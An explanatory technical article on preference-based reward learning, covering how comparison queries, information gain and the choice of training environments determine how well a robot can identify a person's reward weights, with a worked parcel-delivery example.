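# Designing environments so that preference queries reveal more about a reward function

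## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods in machine learning and robotics for estimating what a person wants from their choices between examples of behaviour. A computer system, the learner, shows two behaviours and the person picks one. The learner then adjusts its estimate of a reward function, a rule that gives every behaviour a number for how good it is. Once the estimate is good enough, an ordinary planning algorithm can use it to search for behaviour that scores well.

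Learning a reward from comparisons is appealing because people find it easy to compare behaviours. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, turned to comparisons because people often struggle to demonstrate the motion they want from a many-jointed robot arm, and struggle even more to give it a numerical score. But each comparison reveals very little about the reward, so much of the research in this field is about choosing which two behaviours to show. The environment limits that choice, because it determines what the robot can do. Environment design for preference learning is the proposal that the learner should choose the environment too.

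### Routes, features and rewards

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a town for an operator who prefers some routes to others. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, model this kind of routing as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task carried out in steps. The states are the places where the robot can be, and the actions in each state are the streets that lead out of it. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. On a dry street the robot reaches the next corner with probability 1, while on an icy slope it might slide back one time in ten. A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions, here one route from depot to door. The process also has a reward function, which the robot does not know. It usually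 has a discount factor too, which makes later rewards count for less, but the example below omits it.

To make the reward learnable, a designer first picks features, the measured quantities of a trajectory on which the reward supposedly depends. Let the parcel robot have two: the length of the route and the length of grass it crosses, both in hundreds of metres. A 400-metre route with 200 metres of grass then has the feature vector Φ(ξ) = (4, 2). The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

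R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ),

where the reward weights w are the unknown numbers saying how much the operator cares about each feature. Learning the reward has become a matter of learning two numbers.

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that the features in the weighted sum can be as complex as one likes. But if the operator also dislikes waking the neighbours and no feature measures noise, no setting of w can express that. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of routes unchanged, so Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) restrict w to vectors of length at most 1 in *CRED*, a paper on searching for environments and questions together.

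Suppose only two candidates remain for the operator's weights. Under w₁ = (−0.6, −0.2), the operator mostly minds distance, and under w₂ = (−0.1, −0.9), they mostly mind grass. Routes A and B lead to one address, and C and D lead to another.

| Route | Length (100 m) | Grass (100 m) | Reward under w₁ | Reward under w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| B | 7 | 0 | −4.2 | −0.7 |
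| C | 4 | 0 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 5.4 | 1 | −3.44 | −1.44 |

### What one answer does to the belief

A preference query shows the operator two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the learner needs a model of how choices relate to rewards. Nearly all the work in this area uses the same one:

P(A preferred to B | w) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

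The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Routes of equal reward each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a route that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) traced the formula to the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 and likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. They also thought the formula underestimates mistakes when the difference in reward is large, because people err at a constant rate however obvious the answer is. Their version adds a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

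The learner's belief is a probability distribution over reward weights. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate by the probability which that candidate gave to the answer, and then rescales so that the total is 1:

p(w | answer) = P(answer | w) p(w) / Σ P(answer | w′) p(w′),

where the sum runs over all candidates w′.

The two candidates, w₁ and w₂, start at 50% each, and the operator is asked to choose between routes A and B. Under w₁, route A leads by 1.4 points, so the model gives an 80% chance that the operator picks it. Under w₂, route A trails by 1.5 points, and the chance is 18%. If the operator picks A, multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that choice gives 0.5 × 0.802 = 0.401 for w₁ and 0.5 × 0.182 = 0.091 for w₂. Dividing each product by their sum gives 81% for w₁ and 19% for w₂. If the operator picks B instead, w₂ rises to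 81%.

In practice, a belief covers infinitely many weight vectors and rarely has a simple formula. Tung, Kumar and colleagues sample from it with a Metropolis algorithm, a standard random-walk technique, and use each sampled vector as w₁ and w₂ are used here.

### What a question is worth

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. It equals H(w) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), in bits: two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a preference query is the fall in entropy that the learner can expect from asking it,

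information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)],

where E stands for the average over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. In the example the belief starts at 1 bit. It would drop to 0.69 bits if the operator chose A and to 0.71 if the operator chose B, and the two answers are about equally likely beforehand. The question is worth 0.30 bits.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that the same quantity can be written the other way round, as

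H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the person's weights. For A and B, the first term is almost exactly 1 bit because the learner can hardly predict the answer. The second term subtracts 0.70 bits because the operator answers inconsistently.

A two-way question can yield at most 1 bit under this formula, because an answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit and the second term can only lower the total. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for these methods, gave this limit as the reason for choosing questions carefully, and Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, made the same point about rewards represented by neural networks.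 Singling out one of a thousand equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits, so it requires about ten questions that each yield a full bit, or more than thirty as informative as the one about A and B. Allowing the person to answer "About Equal", as Bıyık, Palan and their co-authors did in some experiments, raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

A question can also reveal nothing about which candidate is correct, even when the operator prefers one route to the other. Route C is shorter than D and crosses less grass. Both candidates score C 1.04 points higher, so under either one the operator has a 74% probability of choosing it. Whichever route the operator picks, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the two candidates by the same factor, so the belief stays at 50–50.

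Pairs with identical features are the extreme case, and they exposed a flaw in an earlier criterion, volume removal. Sadigh and her co-authors had used it to choose the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the candidate weights. According to a proof in the 2019 paper, showing the same trajectory twice maximises this criterion, because the learner is then as unsure as possible which copy the person will pick. In practice, volume removal led to questions with nearly identical options, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain gives a pair of identical trajectories its lowest possible value, zero. Fifteen people who answered queries in simulated tasks and twelve who watched a real robot rated the information-gain questions easier in every task.

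How much a query reveals also depends on which features the person attends to. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) add a short note to each query on which features to look at, and their choice model leaves out all the others. Comparing two trajectories with the same values for those features then yields no information, however much the trajectories differ otherwise.

According to Dennler and colleagues, the two trajectories in an ideal pair earn equal reward under the current best estimate of the weights, so that the person's answer breaks the tie. Their features should also be far apart, so that the person can distinguish them. A and B come close to this. Under the average of w₁ and w₂ they score −2.5 and −2.45, yet one is nearly twice as long as the other and only one touches grass. Dennler and colleagues also note that, as the estimate approaches the true weights,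 this criterion favours behaviours with rewards near zero, so the person sees no improvement even though the learning is going well.

### Where the questions come from

Finding such a pair is a hard search problem. Planning the best sequence of questions in advance is NP-hard, and in practice infeasible for all but tiny cases, so learners work greedily, searching only for the best next question. Even that requires searching over two whole trajectories at once. Sadigh and her co-authors generated the trajectories from scratch by optimising over the robot's continuous controls. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, found this approach slow and proposed producing questions in batches.

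The simpler and more widely adopted remedy was to search a pool generated in advance. For their 2019 experiments, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 queries by having the simulated robots act at random, then picked the best-scoring query from the pool at each step. Merker and colleagues still use this method. Their pool for a simulated robot arm holds 50,000 trajectories, which they made by joining 5,000 random pairs of start and goal positions and bending each path in ten random ways. They set aside 30,000 of these trajectories for training and querying, which allows about 450 million pairs.

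The other source of questions is behaviour the learner has already produced. Christiano and colleagues trained a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on the current reward estimate while people compared clips of one or two seconds of its recent behaviour. They used several reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. Later systems store past behaviour in a replay buffer and draw queries from it. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) samples segments evenly from the buffer and keeps the pairs with the largest variance in predicted preference. *UBP2* (2026) also takes candidates from the buffer, but scores them by adding the average prediction to the spread of the predictions. In a Bayesian setting,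 the nearest equivalent is to plan for the average reward under the current belief and mix in some random actions. Tung and colleagues use one random action in four when they reproduce this approach as a baseline.

A pool of random behaviour rarely contains a long, purposeful route. If a delivery passes twelve junctions with three exits each, a robot that turns at random follows any particular route about once in 531,000 attempts. A pool of half a million random drives would therefore contain that route roughly once, and a useful query needs two purposeful routes. A pool of the learner's own behaviour lacks variety instead. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) observes that policies trained on the current reward estimate tend to generate similar queries, which leave parts of the reward untested. For example, a parcel robot that has settled on w₁ will take the short grassy route everywhere,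 and comparing two such routes reveals little about how much grass matters. *PB²* addresses this by training a population of policies with a bonus for behaving distinguishably from one another.

Bıyık, Palan and their co-authors proved that greedy questioning gathers nearly as much information as the best possible sequence of questions, if it may ask somewhat more of them. This guarantee doesn't help here, because the proof assumes a finite set of queries and the best possible sequence comes from that same set. If few queries in the set are informative, greedy questioning can come close to the best sequence and still reveal little about the reward.

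Bigger pools and more varied policies can fill some of these gaps, but in all of this work the robot usually stays in one environment, which also limits the questions it can ask. Sadigh and her co-authors noted in 2017 that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories that the learner meets in training. Suppose the parcel robot works in a town where grass lies only along detours, so that the grassier of two routes is always the longer one. Every question it can ask then resembles the one about C and D. The question about A and B would separate the two candidates far better, but the town has no such pair of routes.

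On a simulated map, though, someone could lay grass across a short cut by changing one setting. Such settings, which include road surfaces, obstacle positions and wind, are called environment parameters and written θ. What changes if the learner can choose θ as well as the two routes, and how should it choose?

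## Why the environment limits what a comparison can reveal

The parcel robot learned nothing from comparing routes C and D, even though the operator preferred one of them. C differs from D by −1.4 in length and −1 in grass, while w₁ differs from w₂ by −0.5 in the weight on length and +0.7 in the weight on grass. Multiplying the matching differences and adding the results gives (−1.4)(−0.5) + (−1)(0.7) = 0. Geometrically, the arrow between the routes is at a right angle to the arrow between the candidates. Whenever this happens, both candidates predict the same answer. For A and B the sum is (−3)(−0.5) + (2)(0.7) = 2.9, so comparing them separates the candidates well.

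A robot can only ask people to compare trajectories that are possible in its environment. If rewards are linear in the trajectories' features, each comparison depends on the vector of feature differences between the two trajectories. When all the available vectors are at right angles to the difference between two candidate reward functions' weights, both functions predict the same answer to every question, so the robot can't distinguish them by choosing its questions better.

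### What unlimited questions leave unknown

The choice model depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For weighted sums, that difference is w · ΔΦ, where ΔΦ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the feature difference of the pair, so the weights affect the answer only through this number.

The environment determines which feature differences exist. Its settings, θ, fix the possible trajectories and their features, and every question compares two of those trajectories. The span of the environment, written V, is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding its feature differences. If every detour in town adds 140 metres of street and 100 metres of grass for each block it goes round, the span is a single line.

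Now suppose a vector u is at a right angle to everything in V. Then u · ΔΦ = 0 for every pair, so every question the robot can ask is like the one about C and D, in that w and w + u predict the same answers. However many questions the robot asks, the ratio between their probabilities never changes from the starting belief. Anything the robot concludes about the direction u must therefore come from its starting assumptions. For example, if the designer requires w to have a length of exactly 1, a robot that has learned the weight on distance in a town without grass can work out the size of the weight on grass, but not its sign.

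Another environment may contain a pair of routes whose feature difference is not orthogonal to u, so the operator's answer to a question about them depends on the missing component. The weights describe the operator's preferences, not the town, so the robot can pool answers from both places. Together, these answers can determine w in every direction in the combined span of the two towns' feature differences. Pooling assumes that the operator judges grass the same way in both towns.

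All of this assumes that the reward is linear in known features, but a similar limit applies more widely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry comparisons identify reward differences only where the collected comparisons cover them.

### The same two routes in different towns

In a smaller numerical example, two routes lead from a depot to a door, one 4 metres long and the other 6. The features are length and metres of grass, and the robot considers two candidate pairs of weights equally likely. Under (−1, 0) the operator minds only distance, and under (−1, −1) they mind a metre of grass as much as a metre of travel.

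| Environment | Short route (length, grass) | Long route (length, grass) | Chance of choosing the short route under (−1, 0) | Chance of choosing the short route under (−1, −1) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paving everywhere | (4, 0) | (6, 0) | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| 2 m of grass on the short route | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | 88% | 50% | about 0.13 bits |
| 4 m of grass on the short route | (4, 4) | (6, 0) | 88% | 12% | about 0.47 bits |
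| A wall across one route | – | – | – | – | no question to ask |

With paving everywhere, the short route scores 2 points higher under both candidate reward functions, so the operator's answer does not help the robot tell them apart. With two metres of grass on the short route, the two routes score equally for an operator who dislikes grass. The robot then expects the operator to choose the short route with a probability of 69%, which leaves it with 0.89 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The operator's inconsistency accounts for 0.76 of those bits, and the answer is expected to provide the other 0.13 as information about the reward function. With four metres of grass, the candidates predict opposite choices. The robot's uncertainty about the answer rises to 1 bit, of which inconsistency accounts for 0.53, so the expected information rises to 0.47 bits.

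The position of the grass matters as well as the amount. Covering the whole long route with grass would yield only 0.06 bits, because both candidates would then favour the short route, one of them overwhelmingly.

These figures measure how well a town separates two particular candidates. If w could be anything, one of these towns would not be enough to determine it. Suppose the robot repeats the question in the paved town until it knows exactly how often the operator chooses the short route. A rate of 88% means that the short route scores 2 points higher. It is 2 metres shorter, so the weight on length is −1, but the weight on grass remains unknown. In the town with 2 metres of grass, a 50–50 split shows only that the two weights are equal, so (−1, −1) and (−3, −3) fit equally well. Each town gives one equation, and solving the two together gives w = (−1, −1).

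A wall changes the transition dynamics. An action that used to take the robot to the next corner now leaves it where it is, so every trajectory through that street disappears. Grass changes the features of a path but not the dynamics, so the robot can still make the same turns and pass the same corners. Other settings change both, as wind does if it pushes the robot off course and the features include noise. Closing a street can only remove feature differences between trajectories, while opening one can add some. Changing a surface can change the direction of an existing difference without adding any trajectories.

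A complete span guarantees only that unlimited answers would be enough to identify the reward. Suppose the parcel robot's town has one detour that adds 140 metres of street and 100 of grass, and another that adds 140 of street and 110 of grass. These differences point in slightly different directions, so they span the whole space. But using the second detour to distinguish w₁ from w₂ yields about 0.0002 bits, less than a thousandth of the 0.30 bits from comparing routes A and B. A learner with a few dozen questions is hardly better off than if both differences pointed in the same direction.

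### A theorem about single environments

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved a formal version of the span argument. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the right answer should pick examples for a learner. Their theorem covers two environments, M₁ and M₂, with the same features and true weights w*. It assumes that people make no errors, so each piece of feedback gives an inequality, w · ΔΦ ≥ 0, where ΔΦ is the preferred trajectory's features minus the rejected one's. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the feasible region.

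If M₂ contains a feature difference outside the span of those in M₁, then according to the theorem, some false weight vector matches w* on all feedback available in M₁ but contradicts it in M₂.

The two-route example illustrates how the proof constructs the false vector. Let M₁ be the paved town, M₂ the town with 4 metres of grass, and w* = (−1, −1).

1. Find a feature difference in M₂ that lies outside the span of M₁. The long route minus the short one gives ΔΦ′ = (2, −4). The true operator prefers the long route by w* · ΔΦ′ = 2 points.
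2. Remove the part of it that lies in the span of M₁, here the length component. What remains points along the grass axis. Choose its sign so that moving along it counts against the true preference, and scale it to u = (0, 1), which gives u · ΔΦ′ = −4.
3. Move from w* along u by some amount ε. No inequality from M₁ changes, because u is at a right angle to all of them.
4. Make ε larger than 2/4 = 0.5, and the preference in M₂ reverses.

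With ε = 1, the construction gives (−1, 0), the candidate that the robot could not rule out in the paved town. The steps are the same for any number of features.

Even when the span is complete, error-free answers leave some ambiguity because each reveals only the sign of w · ΔΦ, not its size. With two features, unlimited feedback then typically narrows the weights to a wedge. Larian and colleagues drew these wedges for 200 layouts of a six-cell grid with grey and white cells, using every optimal demonstration in each layout. Some wedges were thin, and others, usually in layouts with more grey cells, were much larger. They present the drawings as evidence that the theorem describes a typical situation, but the drawings mix two effects: whether the span is complete and which inequalities the trajectories supply. With two features, a missing direction would normally leave half of all candidates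 feasible, so the thin wedges must come from layouts whose span is complete. Those layouts still differ in which inequalities their trajectories supply.

In theory, noise in people's choices removes this second kind of ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a reward that is a table with a separate number for every transition (a state, an action and the next state). If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and the number of comparisons is unlimited, the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of each reward difference. Comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour then determine the whole table, except for transitions that cannot happen in the environment.

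Comparisons between complete trajectories from the usual starting states leave slightly more of the reward undetermined. They cannot determine the entries for unreachable transitions or detect potential shaping, a change to the reward that cancels out over a whole trajectory. For example, the reward could grant 5 points for entering the market square and deduct 5 for leaving it. If a route starts and ends elsewhere, its total would not change, ignoring the discount factor. Error-free comparisons also leave the scale of the reward undetermined, and sometimes more than that. Whether the reward is a table or a weighted sum, comparisons cannot put a value on something that never happens in the environment.

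### What demonstrations add

Much of the theory about learning from several environments concerns demonstrations rather than comparisons. A difficulty particular to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the way someone acts, is that each choice reflects both the immediate reward and the prospects that follow. For example, if the operator drives the robot and always turns into Bridge Street, they may like the bridge or they may like what lies beyond it.

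Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much this mixing hides. They assumed a demonstrator who earns a bonus for varied behaviour and so takes every action with some probability. For observed behaviour π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, they proved that the reward must have the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

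Here λ is the strength of the bonus, γ is the discount factor, T is the transition dynamics, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The function v gives the total reward, including the bonus, that the demonstrator can expect from each state onwards. Any v yields exactly one reward function that explains the behaviour, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which v is right.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The observed action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this limit to both Cao and colleagues and a 2002 paper by the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and stresses that richer data from the same environment does not remove it.

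A second environment can. If a demonstrator with the same reward acts under different dynamics or a different discount factor, the formula gives a second expression for the same f. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates f and leaves n × k linear equations in the 2n unknown values of v, n for each environment. Cao and colleagues showed that the reward is then unique up to an added constant, provided the environments are value-distinguishing. This means that whenever two functions g and h satisfy

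g(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) g(s′) = h(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) h(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. (The tildes mark the second environment.) In the example, the town could close the far end of the bridge. If the operator still turns into Bridge Street, they like the bridge. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to experiments of this kind, in which researchers watch how people's behaviour changes from one environment to another, as a possible route to identification.

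Cao and colleagues' definition of value-distinguishing is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test that a computer can run. The test is to build one matrix from the dynamics and discount factors of both environments and compute its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

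The environments do not have to differ much to pass. In all 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35, the required number. Two 100-cell grids also passed, although their only difference was that an action sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. These tests assume exact knowledge of the demonstrators' behaviour. Cao and colleagues warned that with estimated behaviour the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not become large errors in the reward. Two nearly parallel detours cause the same problem for comparisons.

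Some rewards can't be inferred from behaviour, however many environments the operator is observed in. Rolland and colleagues considered exogenous variables, parts of the state that change regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. Suppose the operator enjoys sunshine. No action brings the sun out, so their enjoyment raises the value of every action equally and never appears in their behaviour. Varying the climate between environments doesn't help. A comparison can avoid this particular failure, because the operator can choose between one trip in the sun and another in the rain.

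Restricting the reward to a few features can also make it possible to determine. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates beyond its control. With 400 states, the test for whether the reward can be determined required a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features, roughly the firm's sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two environments determined it exactly, because none of the features could represent a reward for high productivity itself.

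These proofs apply to preference queries only by analogy. A person who compares two complete routes judges everything that happens on them, so there are no hidden prospects to infer, but a single environment may not offer routes whose features differ in a suitable way. The demonstration results also assume that only the dynamics or the discount factor changes between environments, while the reward for each state and action stays fixed. In that framework, laying grass on a street creates a new environment only if the description of a state includes its surface.

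### Picking environments with the true reward in hand

If some environments reveal more than others, an algorithm could select the more revealing ones. Larian and colleagues built such an algorithm. They began by comparing kinds of feedback, including preference comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, in which a person improves a trajectory the robot has just carried out, and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot. A stop counts as a preference for standing still over what the robot would have done next.

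With five randomly drawn queries in a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest feasible region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration supplies many inequalities because it contrasts the chosen action with every alternative in each state it visits, while each of the other kinds of feedback supplies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A demonstration shows only that the best trajectory beats others from the same start, but comparisons can also rank two poor trajectories or two that start in different places. The paper proves that comparisons leave a smaller region than each of the other kinds, assuming at least one comparison adds information the other feedback does not already imply.

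Larian and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random draws each. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries but never caught up. Drawing queries at random probably favors demonstrations, because an active learner would choose its comparisons. Counting queries also treats a demonstration and a comparison as equal, although a comparison is usually easier to give.

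The algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), picks environments first and feedback second. It first lists every distinct inequality that any available feedback could produce in any training environment. An outer search then adds environments one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributes the most new inequalities, until the chosen environments can produce the whole list. An inner search selects feedback from those environments in the same greedy way until it covers every inequality. The learner then fits weights to the selected feedback.

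Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two families of 50 grid environments. Within each family, the layouts varied but the true reward did not. GridWorld environments had 36 cells and also varied in their features. LavaMiniGrid environments contained a goal and some lava, and the true weights were −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it and −0.05 per step. The researchers held out ten environments in each family from teaching and used them to measure regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned weights instead of the true ones. They averaged regret over ten repetitions of the whole experiment.

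With HSCOT, held-out regret was zero in GridWorld for every kind of feedback and close to zero in LavaMiniGrid. A baseline that drew the same amount of feedback uniformly across the environments had higher regret in every case. HSCOT also collected all the inequalities, while the baseline collected only a small fraction. Regret was highest for emergency stops, averaging 0.188 across all 50 lava environments, compared with zero for comparisons, corrections and demonstrations.

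Comparisons did worse than emergency stops under the baseline in LavaMiniGrid. Although the environment contained lava, two random trajectories seldom differed in how much of it they touched, so comparing them revealed little about the largest weight in the reward function. Emergency stops revealed more because people hit the stop just as the robot was about to enter the lava.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing environments. For comparisons, HSCOT used an average of 6.3 environments in GridWorld and 7.5 in LavaMiniGrid, against 7.2 and 7.9 for the baseline, so both spread their questions about equally widely. But HSCOT also chose the feedback within each environment, while the baseline chose neither deliberately. Separating the two effects would require a version that picks environments carefully and feedback at random, or the reverse.

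The main limitation is that HSCOT's teacher knows w*, so it has every answer, free of errors, before the first question. A learner can work out which feature differences an environment offers from its dynamics and features alone, but it has to ask the person which trajectory in each pair they prefer. The results therefore show that a handful of well-chosen environments can be enough to teach a reward that transfers to new layouts. A learner would have to find such environments while still unsure what the reward is.

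### When ambiguity does no harm

Much of this ambiguity may not matter. If the robot will only ever work in the paved town, it will take the short route whether or not the operator dislikes grass, so finding out would waste the operator's time.

Skalse and colleagues made this point precise by treating ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. By this standard, most kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only an order, which is not enough for weighing uncertain outcomes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) contains a related result for demonstrations. Observed behaviour determines how much better one policy is than another, even though it does not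 determine the reward, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, but this generally fails if either changes.

For comparisons with a linear reward, the condition follows from the span argument. If every feature difference in the new environment lies in the span of the old one, then w and w + u rank all its trajectories identically, so the robot doesn't need to know which is right. Rolland and colleagues proved a counterpart for demonstrations: the known environments suffice for a new one exactly when observing an expert there would reveal nothing further about the reward. They tested this in a grid with wind, an exogenous variable that makes it impossible to fully identify the reward. After four experts had acted under different wind patterns, further experts added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was wrong, but it produced the right policy under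 a wind pattern none of the experts had faced.

When the condition fails, the possible harm depends on the kind of feedback. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the reward may depend on the state in which a step ends, rewards learned from demonstrations can be almost arbitrary wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Noisy comparisons leave harmful gaps only for transitions that could not occur before, because potential shaping never changes which policy is best. So a robot that has learned from unlimited comparisons can still choose badly when it meets something new, such as its first stretch of grass.

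In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) objected that a verdict of harmless or harmful is too coarse, because a small loss may be acceptable. They proposed a numerical measure that considers each decision the system could make under the reward in the feasible set where it does worst, and then selects the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss is the uninformativeness of the feedback for the intended use.

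In the worked example, a simulated person, Alice, attaches different values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much better she would rate a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not settle which policy she preferred. Taking the midpoint, 0.2, limits the worst possible error to 0.82. Using an arbitrary feasible reward, as most methods do, could double that to 1.64.

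The same calculation works for the two routes. Suppose the robot has asked all its questions in the paved town, and both candidates remain. The uninformativeness is zero for further work in the paved town. In the town with 4 metres of grass, one route is 2 points better than the other under one candidate and 2 points worse under the other candidate. The best the robot can do is toss a coin, with an expected loss of 1 point whichever candidate is right.

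In the town with 2 metres of grass, the short route is better under (−1, 0) and ties under (−1, −1). A robot that will only work there can take the short route without asking. A question in that town would still yield 0.13 bits, but the answer would never change what the robot does there. An environment where queries reveal a lot about the weights may therefore do little to improve the robot's decisions, and a learner that ranks environments by expected regret can choose differently from one that ranks them by information gain.

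## Choosing the environment expected to reduce uncertainty most

A robot that can redesign the town needs a way to rank the possible designs. The oldest criterion extends information gain from a question to a setting: an environment is worth the information that the robot expects from the feedback it would collect there. If the feedback is the answer to one preference query, and the robot picks the two routes itself, an environment is worth as much as the best question in it,

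value(θ) = max [H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]],

where the maximum runs over all pairs of trajectories that are possible under θ. The first term is the same for every θ, because laying grass in a simulator tells the robot nothing about the operator. Environments differ only in how uncertain the robot expects to be after the answer.

In the two-route example, the robot would build the town with 4 metres of grass, where the question is expected to provide 0.47 bits. It can calculate this before asking anything, because each candidate reward function implies an answer to every question in every town. The calculation requires finding the possible trajectories in each town and then the best pair among them. If someone else picks the pair, or it is picked at random, the robot ranks towns by the average information over pairs instead of the maximum, so a town with one revealing pair among thousands of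 uninformative ones ranks lower.

A comparison yields at most 1 bit in any environment, but a well-chosen environment can bring it closer to that limit. Suppose the robot makes the town with 4 metres of grass three times larger, so that the short route crosses 12 metres of grass and the long route follows 18 metres of paving. The two candidate reward functions still predict opposite choices, but the margin grows from 2 points to 6, and the information gain rises to 0.98 bits. The criterion therefore favours exaggerated environments, where the choice model predicts that people almost never make mistakes. If people answer at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the larger town yields only 0.70 bits.

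### Starting positions and other drivers

Part of the environment was already adjustable in 2017. Sadigh and colleagues worked with simulated driving, where a question shows two ways of driving a car among other moving vehicles. As *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* sets out the method, a query has four parts: the starting state x⁰, the actions u of the other agents, and the action sequences a and b that produce the two trajectories A and B. The learner searches over all four at once for

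max min { E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] }.

Each expectation is the share of the belief that one of the answers would remove, and taking the minimum guards against the case where the person gives the less useful answer. Both trajectories share x⁰ and u, so both count as environment parameters here. The search could move the other car into the lane ahead if that made a better question, but it could not change the physics or the features.

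This objective is volume removal, which gives its highest score to queries that compare two identical trajectories. This flaw becomes more serious when the learner also chooses the environment. The learner can show the same trajectory twice in any environment, so all environments tie for the highest score. Under information gain, an environment scores well only if it contains two trajectories whose comparison would help identify the reward function.

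Sadigh and her co-authors found that their algorithm converged faster than versions that did not choose questions actively or did not generate them from scratch. Neither comparison isolates the effect of choosing the starting state or the other car's actions. A year later, Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other agents' actions in their experiments, rather than choosing them, to make the trajectories more realistic.

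### Behaviour that the training environment never produces

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, went further by showing people behaviour that may be impossible in the training environment. They illustrate this with the trolley problem. Suppose that in every common situation, either one track is empty or the trolley is already heading for the smaller group. A consequentialist and someone who refuses to harm one person to save others then give the same verdicts. To tell them apart, a learner has to invent a scene with several people on the current track and fewer, but at least one, on the other.

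Their method, ReQueST, first lets the agent act at random in the training environment and fits a model of the starting states and the dynamics to what happens. It then searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J scores how useful the trajectory would be as a question, p is its probability under the fitted model, and λ sets how much realism counts. The user does not compare trajectories but labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats.

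ReQueST generates trajectories with four versions of J. One favors disagreement among the networks, one favors high predicted reward, one favors low predicted reward, and one favors novelty. The disagreement score is the average divergence of each network's prediction from their shared mean. It equals the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This is the second form of information gain from the first section, with the four networks as equally likely candidates, except that ReQueST averages it over the trajectory's steps.

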